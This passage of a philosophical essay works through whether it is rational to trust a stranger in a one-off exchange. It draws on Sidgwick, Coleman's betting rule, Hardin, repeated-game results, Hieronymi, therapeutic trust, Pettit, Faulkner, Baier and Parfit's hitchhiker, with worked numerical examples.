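Sidgwick does not conclude that B should give up morality. In ordinary cases, duty and interest agree, and reason decisively supports keeping faith. In the rare cases of conflict, practical reason is "divided against itself" and ceases to move B either way, so he will follow whichever of his feelings is stronger. In practice this brings Sidgwick close to Hume, for whom B's feelings about treachery settle the matter. But Hume did not think reason required anything of B, whereas Sidgwick thinks it requires two things that B cannot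 do together.

Sidgwick thought only a moral order of the universe could remove the conflict. If God rewards people who do their duty and punishes those who do not, then keeping faith is always in B's interest in the end, and B never has to choose between duty and self-interest. This resembles Hobbes's solution, but with a judge who detects every breach. Sidgwick wished it were true, but he noted that many human desires are disappointed, and he found no clear intuition that virtue will be rewarded. In 1882 he became the first president of the Society for Psychical Research, which looked for evidence of life after death, among other things.

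At the end of the book, Sidgwick left open whether we may accept a belief because our moral thinking would be inconsistent without it. If scientists accept some universal principles only because they are strongly inclined to and need them to make their beliefs cohere, it is hard to forbid accepting a moral belief on the same grounds, but if scientists have other grounds for all their principles, the comparison with science doesn't justify doing so in ethics.

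### Replies to the dualism

David Brink has suggested that Sidgwick's two theories answer different questions. On his reading, utilitarianism tells B what he morally ought to do, and egoism tells him what it is rational to do. B morally ought to return the 15 and would be rational to keep it, and these claims are compatible, just as a meal can be both delicious and unhealthy. The solution is neat but hard to find in Sidgwick, who used one basic idea of "ought" for both theories. He says that when we call conduct reasonable, whether morally or prudentially, we mean that we judge it ought to be done. If Brink is right, the Foole is mostly right too, since he never denied that breaking a covenant is unjust.

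*Sidgwick on Practical Reason* (2001) offers a second interpretation. On this reading, Sidgwick thinks people use practical reason to work out their obligations from a view of the good they already hold, and cannot use it to choose that view. B can then reason correctly from his own happiness to keeping the money, or from everyone's happiness to returning it. This removes the contradiction within reason, but it also means B cannot use reason to decide which end to start from.

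Others accept that the two claims conflict and argue that one of them is an illusion. Sidgwick's own test supports this approach, since he thought that when two apparently self-evident claims conflict, at least one is mistaken. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in later work, argue that the mistake is egoism. Natural selection would have favoured creatures who felt sure that their own interests came first, whether or not this was true, so our confidence in egoism is poor evidence for it. Natural selection would not have favoured equal concern for strangers, which they think we reach by reasoning. Sidgwick had already said that such an argument must show that the causes of a belief tended to make it false.

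The argument probably does not show this. Natural selection also explains why we are so sure that our own pain is bad, and universal benevolence extends that conviction to everyone. If the conviction's origin discredits it, benevolence loses its starting point too. And Sidgwick took egoism seriously mainly because persons are distinct, which is true however they came to care about it.

Parfit kept both kinds of reason but thought we can roughly weigh them against each other. On his view, a slight benefit to ourselves is not sufficient reason to let a stranger die, though in many less extreme cases we have sufficient reason to act either way. This seems the best of the replies, because Sidgwick's view implies that reason is equally divided however small the sacrifice and however large the harm. If A will starve without her 15, Parfit's view implies that B does not have sufficient reason to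 keep the money. With more ordinary stakes, B may have sufficient reason either to return it or to keep it, and then A can learn nothing about what he will do from knowing that he is reasonable.

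## Trust as a calculated risk

A may know that B is reasonable without knowing whether he will return the money, but she can still estimate how likely he is to do so and judge whether the risk is worth taking. The sociologist James Coleman, like Gambetta, treated trust as such an estimate, and Hardin added an account of why people do what they are trusted to do.

### The betting rule

Coleman (1982), in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, describes a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, one Friday afternoon. He needed £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without payment and a lost weekend would cost him at least £20,000. The manager telexed a bank in Amsterdam, which put the money at the yard's disposal within minutes, with nothing signed. The manager described such decisions as "a simple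 mathematical equation with one unknown quantity", the unknown being whether the loan would work out.

Coleman argues that a person deciding whether to trust weighs the same things as a person deciding whether to bet. Let p be the chance that the trustee performs, L what the truster loses by betrayal, and G what she gains if the trustee performs. Trusting pays on average when

pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p/(1 − p) > L/G.

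The left side of the second inequality is the odds that the trustee performs. In the standard exchange, A loses 10 if B keeps everything and gains 5 if he shares, so she needs odds better than 2 to 1, which means p must exceed 2/3. The hundred As who sent their money ended up worse off overall because only sixty Bs were honest, and they needed at least sixty-seven.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If B returned 20 instead of 15, A would gain 10 and p would only have to exceed 1/2. If the Hambros manager expected to earn £2,000 from the shipowner's later business, he had to be more than 99 per cent sure of repayment. Someone can therefore follow a stranger's directions and refuse to lend an old friend her savings without thinking the stranger more honest. The rule assumes that the truster neither likes nor dislikes risk. If losing 10 would hurt A as much as losing 20 would hurt someone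 richer, L is in effect 20 and, with the original return of 15, p must exceed 4/5.

Gambetta's definition requires only that the probability be high enough, and Coleman's rule gives the threshold. The rule also explains what trusters try to find out. Coleman thinks p is often the least known of the quantities, so trusters look for information that will move their estimate of it well above or well below the threshold. Sometimes another person supplies it. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer's hay baler broke with rain on the way, and a neighbour fetched a second farmer, who baled the field for the cost of his fuel. The second farmer had never met the first, but he knew the neighbour and the farm. The neighbour acted as an adviser, who raises the truster's estimate of p and stakes only his reputation for good judgment. Hambros acted as a guarantor, which makes L smaller, since it would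 have had to repay the Amsterdam bank if the shipowner defaulted.

Critics object that this is a theory of reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Karen Jones calls such theories "risk-assessment views", and that they make no attempt to separate trust from mere reliance. A farmer could use the same rule to bet on dry weather. Laurence Becker similarly complained that trust of this kind is in the end indistinguishable from knowledge and power. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* gives Hardin's answer, which is that trust does not apply when I am holding a gun to your head, because I can be almost certain what you will do. That separates trust from certainty but not from a bet on the weather. Coleman has a simpler defence, which is that his rule is meant to settle whether A should go first, whatever we call her attitude. If she would mind being cheated more than being unlucky,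 she can count the extra hurt as part of L.

### Where the estimate comes from

Faulkner uses Bernard Williams's list of four general motives for cooperating: fear of sanctions, particular self-interest, a positive view of cooperation itself, and a positive view of friendly relations. Sanctions may be formal, as when a court fines a cheat or a profession strikes him off, or informal, as when people shun him.

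A can estimate p by asking which of these motives apply in her case. Suppose she thinks that 30 in every 100 traders value cooperation or friendly relations enough to return the money whatever happens, that another 50 will return it only if they fear sanctions or want more business, and that the other 20 will cheat regardless. If B expects to deal with her again, p is 0.8 and she should send her 10. If he is leaving town tonight and nobody will hear what he did, p is 0.3 and she should keep it, even though her opinion of traders' characters is the same.

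### Encapsulated interest

In Hardin's theory of encapsulated interest, B looks after A's interests because he wants to go on dealing with her. Cook, in *Trust in Society*, points out that he may also do so because he cares so much about A that her welfare is one of the things he wants. The theory therefore covers parents and lovers as well as business partners. It excludes people who help purely because it is right, though Cook thinks that many apparent examples of such people fit Hardin's account better when we look closely.

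Hardin can thus separate trust from reliance, which Coleman does not do. Kant's neighbours could rely on his morning walk, but Hardin argues that they could trust him to take it only if he had their interests at heart when he decided to go, and he was not thinking of them.

One argument for the theory is that one person can trust B and another distrust him without either being wrong. If trustworthiness were a trait of character, one of them would have to be mistaken. Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, observes that people often have such opposite relationships with the same person. A dealer may have good reason to look after a customer of twenty years and none to look after a tourist.

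Hardin treats reputation the same way, as a claim about a trader's future interests rather than a verdict on his past character. John Wanamaker built a Philadelphia department store by promising full refunds with no questions asked, at a time when nearly all sellers left buyers to look out for themselves. Customers did not need to know whether he was a good man, because he plainly wanted them to come back. Hardin also sees that this has limits, and asks who you would trust to buy your house with an unenforceable promise of large monthly payments for twenty years.

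The employer who treats women well because he likes to daydream about them seems to count as trustworthy on Hardin's theory. Hardin has a partial reply, since he holds that we trust people to do particular things. The women may be right to trust this man to pay them properly and wrong to trust him to respect them. The betting rule gives them a further reason for caution, since his good behaviour depends on a fantasy that may fade. This is enough for a woman deciding whether to take the job, but it does not answer the objection that his motive makes him untrustworthy even while he behaves well. Hardin would have to say that "trustworthy" sometimes carries a moral judgment that his theory leaves out. That seems true, and the judgment matters more in choosing a friend than in choosing an employer.

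One-off dealings are a bigger problem because, as Faulkner points out, B has this reason to care about A's interests only while they go on dealing. Hardin largely accepts this. He says that encapsulated interest cannot regulate our dealings with everyone, and that with strangers we use other devices, such as a professional body that certifies competence or a neighbour who recommends a plumber. He also accepts that A could trust B because she knows he is morally committed to keeping agreements, but he thinks this kind of trust is much rarer. In the private one-off exchange, then, A has to know something about B's character, and if she does not, Hardin gives her no reason to send the money. The betting rule still applies, so she should keep her 10 unless she has grounds for putting p above 2/3.

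### Learning from small trusts

A can sometimes get those grounds by starting small. Suppose that B is equally likely to be reliable or an opportunist. A reliable B always honours A's trust, while an opportunist honours a small trust half the time, to keep A interested, and always betrays a large one. Out of 400 such Bs, all 200 reliable ones honour a first small trust, and so do 100 of the 200 opportunists. Of the 300 who honour it, 200 are reliable, so a B who has done so has a two in three chance of being reliable. Each further small trust halves the number of opportunists who have not yet betrayed A.

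| Small trusts honoured | Reliable Bs | Opportunists not yet exposed | Chance that B is reliable | A's average result if she now sends 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 2/3 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 4/5 | 12 |
| 3 | 200 | 25 | 8/9 | 13.3 |

A should not send 10 at the start. After B has honoured her trust once, sending the 10 and keeping it leave her equally well off on average, and after two such times she should send it. A single betrayal proves that B is an opportunist.

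Suppose A can first make small trusts, sending 1 each time and getting back 1.5 or nothing. She can try two of them and send the 10 only if B honours both. On average, this plan earns her about 1.6, whereas sending the 10 at once loses 2.5. According to Cook's summary of work by the sociologist Carol Heimer, arrangements that limit losses can have the same effect, because they let people who do not yet trust each other take tentative steps and find out more.

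Small trusts give A evidence only if opportunists sometimes betray them. If opportunists honoured nine in ten, A would need to see seven honoured before the odds that the other person was trustworthy passed 2 to 1. If opportunists honoured every small trust, as a sensible knave would, the probability would still be 1/2 after a thousand.

She gets none of this evidence unless she trusts someone. A person who trusts too readily is soon cheated and becomes more careful, but a person who trusts too little never finds out how many people would have returned her money. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, argues that a theory of rational trust has to start from what each person knows, and that bad early experience may leave someone with less trust and so with fewer chances of mutual gain. Such a person's caution can be reasonable given her evidence, even if it rests on a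 false estimate of how trustworthy other people are.

A first small trust may be worth making for what she learns from it, even if she would expect to lose by it taken alone. Suppose she thinks that only one B in five is reliable. The first small trust then has a 60 per cent chance of success, which is below 2/3, so taken alone it loses her 0.1 on average. But if she plans to go on as long as B performs, and to send the 10 after four successes, the whole plan earns her about 0.5 on average.

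### When both know which round is last

Backward induction seemed to show that A should never send money in any of ten rounds. The argument assumes she is certain that B is selfish. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the argument can fail if she has a small doubt about this.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets more than 1 and leaves the other with less than 0. If the game is repeated with a known last round and each player is certain that the other is selfish, both defect in every round. Kreps and his co-authors supposed instead that one player thinks there is a small chance the other always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move.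 A selfish player now has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If he defects after his opponent has cooperated, he reveals that he is selfish, and both then defect for the remaining rounds and get 0 in each. While many rounds remain, he loses more this way than he can gain from one defection.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the series. If a lone defector gets 1.5, his victim loses 1, and the doubt is one in ten, then in the equilibria that are best for the players, nobody defects while more than 73 rounds remain. An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither player could do better by changing his own. The true figure is probably much lower than 73, since Kreps and his colleagues point out that their limits are loose.

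The same method works for the standard exchange. Suppose A thinks there is some chance that B is reliable and will always share, and that otherwise he is selfish. In the last round she sends her money only if that chance is at least 2/3. With two rounds left, a selfish B may share, because if he kept the 30 now, A would know he was selfish and send nothing in the last round. In equilibrium he shares just often enough that, after seeing him share, A puts the chance that he is reliable at exactly 2/3. If she initially put that chance at p, the probability that she sees him share is 1.5p. She is willing to send if 1.5p is at least 2/3, so p must be at least 4/9. Each extra round multiplies the minimum p by 2/3.

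| Rounds left | Chance that B is reliable must be at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.7% |

With ten rounds to go, A should send her money even if she thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that B is reliable. If she puts the chance at 10 per cent, a selfish B always shares until the last six rounds, when he may keep the money, whether the game lasts ten rounds or a hundred. Until then she learns nothing about him, since a reliable B would also share, but she earns 5 a round.

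Only some doubts have this effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kreps and colleagues found that if one player might enjoy mutual cooperation and the other is known to be selfish, both defect in every round. This kind of doubt must apply to both players for cooperation to be possible, and even then it is not guaranteed. Cooperation is easier in the standard exchange because only B can cheat. In one odd case, a player knows that his opponent is selfish, but the opponent does not know that he knows, and both cooperate until near the end. Doubt about the number of rounds can have the same effect, and *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small amount is enough. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted the players' behaviour well.

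A single exchange has no later rounds, so a 2 per cent chance that B is not selfish is too small to make it rational for A to trust B, and she needs that chance to be 2/3.

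## Can there be good reasons to trust beyond the evidence?

In a single exchange, A needs to be more than 2/3 sure that B will return the money. But people who trust someone do not usually look for evidence, and looking can spoil the trust, as when a car owner stands over the mechanic all afternoon. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even when they are healthy. Some precautions do no harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who buy extra insurance when they lend a teenager the car. This shows no distrust, because it limits their loss without their having to watch the driver.

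Trust also changes how people treat the evidence they already have. Judith Baker pointed out that we may go on trusting a friend accused of wrongdoing, even when the evidence suggests she is guilty. Karen Jones explained this by treating trust as an optimistic feeling about another person's goodwill and competence, which affects how we interpret what they do.

Much of the resistance to evidence against a friend is ordinary good reasoning. Suppose twenty years of friendship have made A 99 per cent sure that her friend is no thief. A report then turns up that is ten times as likely if the friend is a thief as if she is not. The odds of innocence fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so A should still be 91 per cent sure that her friend is innocent. The same report should make a stranger who began by thinking guilt and innocence equally likely 91 per cent sure that she is guilty. If the report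 were a thousand times as likely if the friend were guilty, A's confidence in her innocence should fall to about 9 per cent. Baker's case is puzzling only if A goes on trusting her friend even then. Wallbank and Reisner, in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*, call trust of this sort non-evidential, because the optimism arises whatever the evidence.

### Trusting for the sake of the benefits

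People can hardly run a business or a marriage without trust, and showing trust can strengthen a friendship or spare somebody's feelings. In *The Reasons of Trust*, Hieronymi (2008) argues that people cannot trust for the sake of these benefits. The benefits may be excellent reasons to act as a trusting person would, but A can trust B only for reasons that bear on whether B is trustworthy.

Holton had used an exercise from drama classes to argue the opposite. One student stands in the middle of a circle with her eyes closed and falls backwards for the others to catch. Holton thought that she could decide to trust them even if she was very unsure that they would catch her. Hieronymi replies that if the student concludes that they will catch her, any fear she still feels is irrational, like fear of the dark, and she can dismiss it. If she remains in doubt, her fear is reasonable, and she falls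 because she thinks the exercise is worth the risk. Hieronymi calls this "entrusting" and thinks it falls short of full trust.

She supports the distinction with an example about a dinner engagement. Two people agree in the morning to meet at a restaurant. During the day, one learns that the other's friends will be celebrating that evening at his favourite restaurant, and she begins to doubt that he will come. She goes anyway, he turns up, and she tells him about her doubts. He is more troubled that she doubted him than impressed that she came.

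On Hieronymi's account, trusting B fully includes believing that he will do what he is trusted to do, and nobody can believe something because the belief would be useful. Believing that B will return the money means having settled whether he will. The benefit to their friendship may convince A that it would be good to trust him, but it doesn't help her settle what he will do. So if an accused friend asks A to believe that she is innocent, A can give her the benefit of the doubt and stand by her in public for the sake of the friendship, but A cannot believe her for that reason. Holton thought that a person might decide to trust and come to believe as a result. Hieronymi answers that such a belief would be unstable, since anyone who realised where it came from would have reason to drop it.

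Hieronymi also compares two ways of telling someone a secret. In one, the speaker is sure that the listener will keep it. In the other, she has doubts but tells him to build trust between them. If he gives the secret away, he betrays her more deeply in the first case, since in the second she can console herself that she knew she was taking a risk. If he keeps it and later learns of her doubts, he may well feel distrusted. Hieronymi concludes that the more a person has to rely on the benefits of trusting as her reason to trust, the less she trusts.

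This raises a puzzle about what full trust can rest on. If A believes B only because his past statements have mostly been accurate, she is treating him like a good thermometer, which cannot betray her. Hieronymi tentatively compares trust to the way people know their own plans. Someone who plans to attend a lecture tomorrow expects to be there because the topic looks interesting and the speaker is a friend, not because of her attendance record. She takes for granted that she will act on such reasons. Similarly, A may expect B to return the money because her dependence on him gives him a reason to do so, while taking his decency for granted. If she has never met him, she still needs grounds for taking his decency for granted.

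### Lending the car to an unreliable teenager

People often hand over something valuable while doubting that they will get it back undamaged. The philosopher Victoria McGeer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes parents who let their teenagers have the house or the family car. The parents believe that the teenagers may well abuse their trust, but hope that being trusted will make them more responsible in time. H. J. N. Horsburgh had discussed this as "therapeutic trust" in 1960.

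Dormandy (2020), introducing a collection on trust and knowledge, considers a father who leaves his teenage daughter in charge of the house for a weekend. He may think it more likely than not that she will wreck it, and still judge that there is no better way to teach her to be trustworthy. Dormandy distinguishes expecting that someone will do something from expecting it of them. A woman may expect that her partner will wash the dishes, because he usually does when she has worked late, but not expect it of him, because it is her turn. The father expects good behaviour of his daughter, even if he does not expect that she will behave well.

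Arnon Keren replies that the father only acts as if he trusts her. Dormandy notes that this reply assumes people trust in order to get what they trust for, and she offers a case in which someone does have that aim. A climber dangling from a cliff can turn only to her bitterest enemy. She thinks he will probably let her fall, but she holds out her hand, hoping that her plight or common decency will move him. Dormandy leaves open whether this is really trust.

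The father's decision depends more on what he stands to gain and lose than on what we call it. Suppose he has the stakes of the standard exchange, losing 10 if she wrecks the house and gaining 5 if she looks after it, and that the lesson is worth another 5 to him however the weekend turns out. He should now leave her the house if the chance that she will look after it is above 1/3, instead of 2/3. If the lesson is worth more than 10, he should go away even if he is certain that she will wreck the place. His hopes for her have changed what he stands to gain, but not his estimate of what she will do this weekend. Hieronymi can accept this, because she never denied that entrusting may be wise.

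Whether we call this trust may matter more to the daughter, who could complain that her father does not really trust her. Thomas Simpson, in *Trust: A Philosophical Study* (2023), suggests why she might mind: trust that follows the evidence shows that the truster has judged someone's character to be good, whereas trust that goes beyond belief shows only the respect owed to any human being. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, denies that her complaint makes therapeutic trust second-rate. She could also complain about a father who waited for a spotless record before he went anywhere, since she would never get the chance to earn one. Carter's later book, *A Telic Theory of Trust* (2024), compares trusting to an archer's shot, which succeeds only if it hits the target. By that standard, the father's trust fails if his daughter wrecks the house, even if he has brought her up well.

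### When trust creates its own grounds

The father hopes that his daughter will become trustworthy over the years. Philip Pettit argued in 1995 that trust can also make someone reliable immediately. Most people want others to think well of them. When A sends her 10, she shows B, and anyone watching, that she takes him to be someone who shares. If he keeps everything, he loses that good opinion, so her trust gives him a new motive to share. A may therefore have reason to trust him even if she had no reason to think him trustworthy beforehand. *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (Pettit 2004) defines trust in the full sense as relying on people openly, expecting that this will give them more reason to prove reliable.

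In *On Being Trusted*, Hertzberg recalls a scene from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* (1950). Pedro, a boy from a brutal street gang in Mexico City, has been sent to a reform school. The director gives him money and sends him out alone on an errand, though it would be in Pedro's interest to run off with it. The director's trust makes Pedro willing to do the errand, and he sets off, but an older boy from the gang robs him and the money is not returned.

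Suppose that 50 out of 100 Bs will return the money whatever they think of A, another 25 will return it only if they see that she thinks well of them, and the other 25 will keep it regardless. If a clerk sends each of them the money by mistake, 50 will return it. If A sends it as a mark of confidence, 75 will. A hundred As who send their money as a mark of confidence end up with 1,125 between them, compared with 1,000 if they had kept it and 750 if they had left it to the clerk. A's confidence raises B's chance of returning the money from 1/2 to 3/4, past the 2/3 threshold. The fewer Bs who would return the money without this effect, the stronger it has to be.

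| Bs who return the money anyway | Share of the others who must respond to trust |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 30% | 52% |
| 10% | 63% |

Trusting people can therefore make the trust justified most easily where it was nearly justified already. Among people who are mostly dishonest, this works only if most of the dishonest ones care a good deal about what A thinks of them.

This kind of trust avoids Hieronymi's argument. If A is going to trust B, the fact that her trust makes him more likely to pay bears on whether he will, whereas the good it would do their friendship does not. William James made a similar point in *The Will to Believe* (1897), where he wrote that faith in a fact can sometimes help to create it. The evidence then supports trust if A trusts and caution if she does not, so she has to choose between them by what each would bring her. Even if she trusts him, a one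 in four chance of losing her money leaves room for doubt, and Hieronymi would say that A does not fully trust B to the extent that she doubts him.

### Where the esteem motive gives out

Faulkner objects that the desire for A's good opinion is only one of B's motives. A would also have to know that it is his strongest, which she does not know in a private one-off exchange with a stranger. Suppose that B values her good opinion as much as 20 units of money. Returning 15 then leaves him with the equivalent of 35, which is better than 30, so he returns it. If the stakes are ten times as high, he gains 150 by cheating and still loses only 20 in esteem, so he cheats. To prevent this, A's trust would have to impress him more as the sums grew, and it is unlikely to impress him ten times as much. B's desire for esteem also protects A only if she will find out that he cheated. If he can pass off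 the theft as bad luck, he keeps both the money and her good opinion.

The motive is weaker still if B suspects that A is using it on purpose. Her trust flatters him because it seems to show that she thinks him honest. If she sends the money only because she has read Pettit and expects flattery to work, it shows that she thinks him vain, and he has no good opinion to lose. If B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her confidence is sincere, her good opinion is worth only 12 to him on average, less than the 15 he gains by cheating. With these figures, he will pay only if he is more than 75 per cent sure that she is sincere. People who trust out of calculation therefore depend on others who trust sincerely, much as the liar in Kant's example depends on people who keep their promises.

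McGeer's account in *Trust, Hope and Empowerment* (2008) is less open to this difficulty. She thinks that hope does much to make trust rational. When the father leaves his daughter the house for the weekend, his confidence shows her a person she could become, and she may want to become that person for her own sake rather than for praise. If so, he has no reason to hide what he is doing, and she would have a reason to look after the house even if he could never find out what had happened there. A hopeful truster still has to be right about the facts. The father has evidence for his hope if his daughter has risen to such occasions before, but his hope is mostly wishful if he has left her the house four times and come home to broken windows each time.

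Faulkner thinks that A should not count on B's wish for esteem, since that would be thinking badly of B. A trustworthy person starts from the fact that someone is depending on him. To trust B is to presume that A's dependence will itself be B's reason to return the money. In *The practical rationality of trust* (2014), Faulkner says that people act out of trust rather than use it as a means to an end, and that trusting commits them to reasoning from this presumption. The general worry that people like money does not defeat the presumption, but particular evidence about B can, and trust then usually gives way to distrust.

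He illustrates the attitude with a thirsty traveller who asks a householder for water from the well in front of the house. The householder refuses and goes inside. If the traveller trusted him only to hand over water from that well, he will think the man has let him down. If he trusts the man himself, he will wait, and the householder will return with clean water from a tank behind the house, because the well is poisoned. The trusting interpretation is correct in this case, and a traveller who demanded proof of goodwill first would have left without water.

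Still, presuming that B will share does not make him share, and if most Bs are cheats, As who trust them will lose money on average. Edward Hinchman made a related objection to Faulkner's view of believing what people tell us in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* (2012), arguing that the reason to believe a speaker comes from the reliability that our trust may produce in the speaker, not from the trust itself. Faulkner concedes part of this. He does not claim that every rational person could be brought to see a reason to trust, and he says that we are lucky to live in times when people value trust and trustworthiness for their own sake. The presumption is therefore reasonable for A if most people around A deserve it, and A needs some evidence that they do.

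### Can we owe someone our trust?

The reasons for trusting discussed so far have mostly concerned A herself or her hopes for B. Cohen argues that trust is good in itself, which gives us a moral reason to trust. He disagrees with the political scientist Margaret Levi, who wrote that trust is neither good nor bad. Trust among members of the mafia is a difficult case for Cohen, though he could say that the harm they do with it outweighs its good. Dormandy makes a similar suggestion about the duties that trust creates.

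Friends seem to have the strongest claim to trust beyond the evidence. A person whose friends believe every accusation against her has reason to think that they were never close. But if Hieronymi is right, nobody can believe a friend out of duty, and a friend who noticed someone trying would probably resent it. Sarah Stroud's *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006) describes how friends look harder at a damaging report than a stranger would, ask who is spreading it and why, and search for a more innocent explanation. A friend can choose to do all this, and it sometimes turns up the truth. But someone who examines only the unwelcome evidence will end up with too high an opinion of her friends. She can reduce this risk by asking whether she would accept the same excuse from a stranger.

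People whom others distrust out of prejudice have a different kind of claim to trust. Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), discusses the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man, is falsely accused of raping a white woman, and the jury convicts him despite strong evidence that he could not have done it. Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, which happens when prejudice leads hearers to believe a speaker less than they should. It wrongs the speaker as a person who knows things and can tell them to others. Robinson needs the jury only to follow the evidence, not to go beyond it, and to correct for a prejudice that makes them feel they already have followed it.

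Jason D'Cruz, in *Humble Trust* (2019), worries about distrust that feels reasonable to the person who has it. Suspicion insults honest people and shuts them out, and they may respond by withdrawing or by caring less about proving the suspicion wrong, which then seems to confirm it. Suppose that in the standard exchange 75 out of 100 Bs would return the money if A trusted them, but she thinks only 50 would and refuses them all. She gives up an average of 1.25 per exchange, and every honest B ends with the 10 he started with instead of the 15 he would have had after paying her back. She will not discover her mistake, because people she never sends money to cannot show her that they would have returned it. D'Cruz recommends that people doubt their own feelings of trust and distrust, and stay curious about who might respond well to trust.

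It is harder to say what A owes B if the statistics really do count against him. Say that 60 out of 100 people in his group return the money and she knows nothing else about him. She can expect an average of 9 back if she sends her 10, so on her evidence she should keep it. Yet if B is one of the sixty, he loses out because of what the other forty would have done. Some philosophers, including Rima Basu, hold that beliefs about people can wrong them, even when there seems to be evidence for the beliefs. If A's estimate does not wrong B, she may still owe him the chance to show what he is like, by trusting him with a small sum or asking him a few questions, when she would lose little by it. In a private one-off exchange she may be unable to do this, and then she does him no wrong by keeping her 10, since nobody has a right to her investment. She would wrong him if she went on to tell other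 people that he is a cheat.

### Should trust or caution be the default?

Baier began *Trust and Its Vulnerabilities*, one of her Tanner Lectures, by observing that most of us are tame enough to take bread from someone's hand, and that we put ourselves in danger by doing so. We could instead refuse all bread until we had checked the person offering it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit pointed out that a person may also neither trust nor distrust someone she knows nothing about. But A has to do something with her money even if she has no opinion about B, so she needs to know whether to lean toward trust or distrust. Ullmann-Margalit had earlier studied presumptions, rules about what to assume until one learns otherwise, such as the presumption that a defendant is innocent. One way to justify such a rule is to compare the harm done by mistakes in each direction.

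On this view, whether to trust by default depends on the stakes, because they determine the odds a truster needs. It makes sense to presume that strangers will give honest directions but not that they will repay large loans, even if they are the same strangers.

Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that, whatever the stakes, A is entitled by default to trust someone to do what a norm in force requires of them, unless she has grounds for doubt. A pharmacist's job requires handing over the right pills, so a customer can trust the pharmacist to do that without first collecting references. On this view, A would be entitled to trust B if he had promised to return 15, but not if he had promised nothing and no rule obliged him to share.

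Their opponents reply that A must learn by observation who can be trusted and when, because a norm may require something that people seldom do. Customers trust pharmacists partly because pharmacists nearly always comply, and would reconsider if one prescription in five were filled wrongly. The two sides may be closer than they sound, since someone who grows up where people mostly keep their promises has a great deal of evidence for the default, even if she could not list it. In the standard exchange, though, A stands to lose twice as much as she can gain, and she knows that B will be tempted. Even if she is permitted to believe that he will pay, she still needs to weigh the chance that he will not.

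### Baier's test

People can trust for reasons they would rather not reveal. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier proposed judging a trusting relationship morally by whether it would survive if each person knew what the other was relying on. By this test, a relationship is bad to the extent that either person relies on something in the other that this knowledge would weaken.

Suppose that B manages A's savings and counts on her never reading the accounts. If she knew this, she would read them, so the relationship fails the test. It also fails if she counts on his fear of her threats, since he would look for a way out once he understood this. It passes if each relies on the other's affection, or on pride in doing a job well, because people usually care more about these things when they learn that someone is depending on them. A relationship based on ordinary self-interest can pass too, since a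 shopkeeper who knows that his customers count on his wish for more business has just as much reason to want it.

The test separates the kinds of trust that are supposed to produce trustworthiness. If A relies on B's vanity, she can hardly tell him so, and the motive will weaken if he guesses. If she relies on his wish to deserve her good opinion, she can tell him without weakening it. Parents can usually tell a teenager that they are nervous about lending the car and hope to be proved wrong. Some teenagers will respond well and others will sulk, so the same arrangement may pass the test in one family and fail it in another. Sidgwick's secret utilitarian fails the test because he can keep A's trust only as long as she does not know about his exceptions.

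A relationship can pass Baier's test and still be a poor risk. B may know that A is relying on his generosity, and A may know that he means well, but he may still have only an even chance of resisting the 30. Applying the test may also damage trust. Baier thought that some forms of trust would survive if each person suddenly understood what the other was relying on, but might not survive the slow and possibly painful process of finding out.

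## Is it rational to keep faith when cheating would pay?

Hobbes, Hume, Kant and Sidgwick agreed that B usually has good reason to return the money, but disagreed about what reason requires when he can keep it safely. A 1984 example by Derek Parfit isolates this question. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He has nothing to give her yet, so he promises a large reward if she drives him home. Once he is home, paying her will be worse for him than not paying, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. He also cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The driver sees that he will not pay and leaves him there.

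Parfit argues that the man cannot save himself just by deciding to pay, because he knows he will not pay when the time comes, and nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. He would have to become a different sort of person before the driver left.

Parfit's hitchhiker ranks his outcomes as B does. He would most like a free ride, then a ride he pays for, and least of all to stay in the desert, just as B would most like 30, then 15, then 10. But the driver can read the hitchhiker's intentions, whereas A usually cannot read B's.

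### A disposition worth having

Gauthier thought the hitchhiker should become someone who pays, and that paying would then be rational. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) first lets the egoist defend himself. The egoist says that he always makes the best reply to what others do, and that if he and another egoist both end up worse off than they might have been, each is a victim of the other's choice and neither has made a mistake.

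Gauthier answers that the egoist's way of choosing affects which choices other people offer him. Someone who cooperates when she expects the other person to cooperate, and otherwise looks after herself, passes up some gains that the egoist would take. But if other people can tell what she is like, she "finds herself with opportunities that the egoist lacks". In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier called her a constrained maximiser and the egoist a straightforward maximiser. She keeps only agreements that are fair and benefit both sides.

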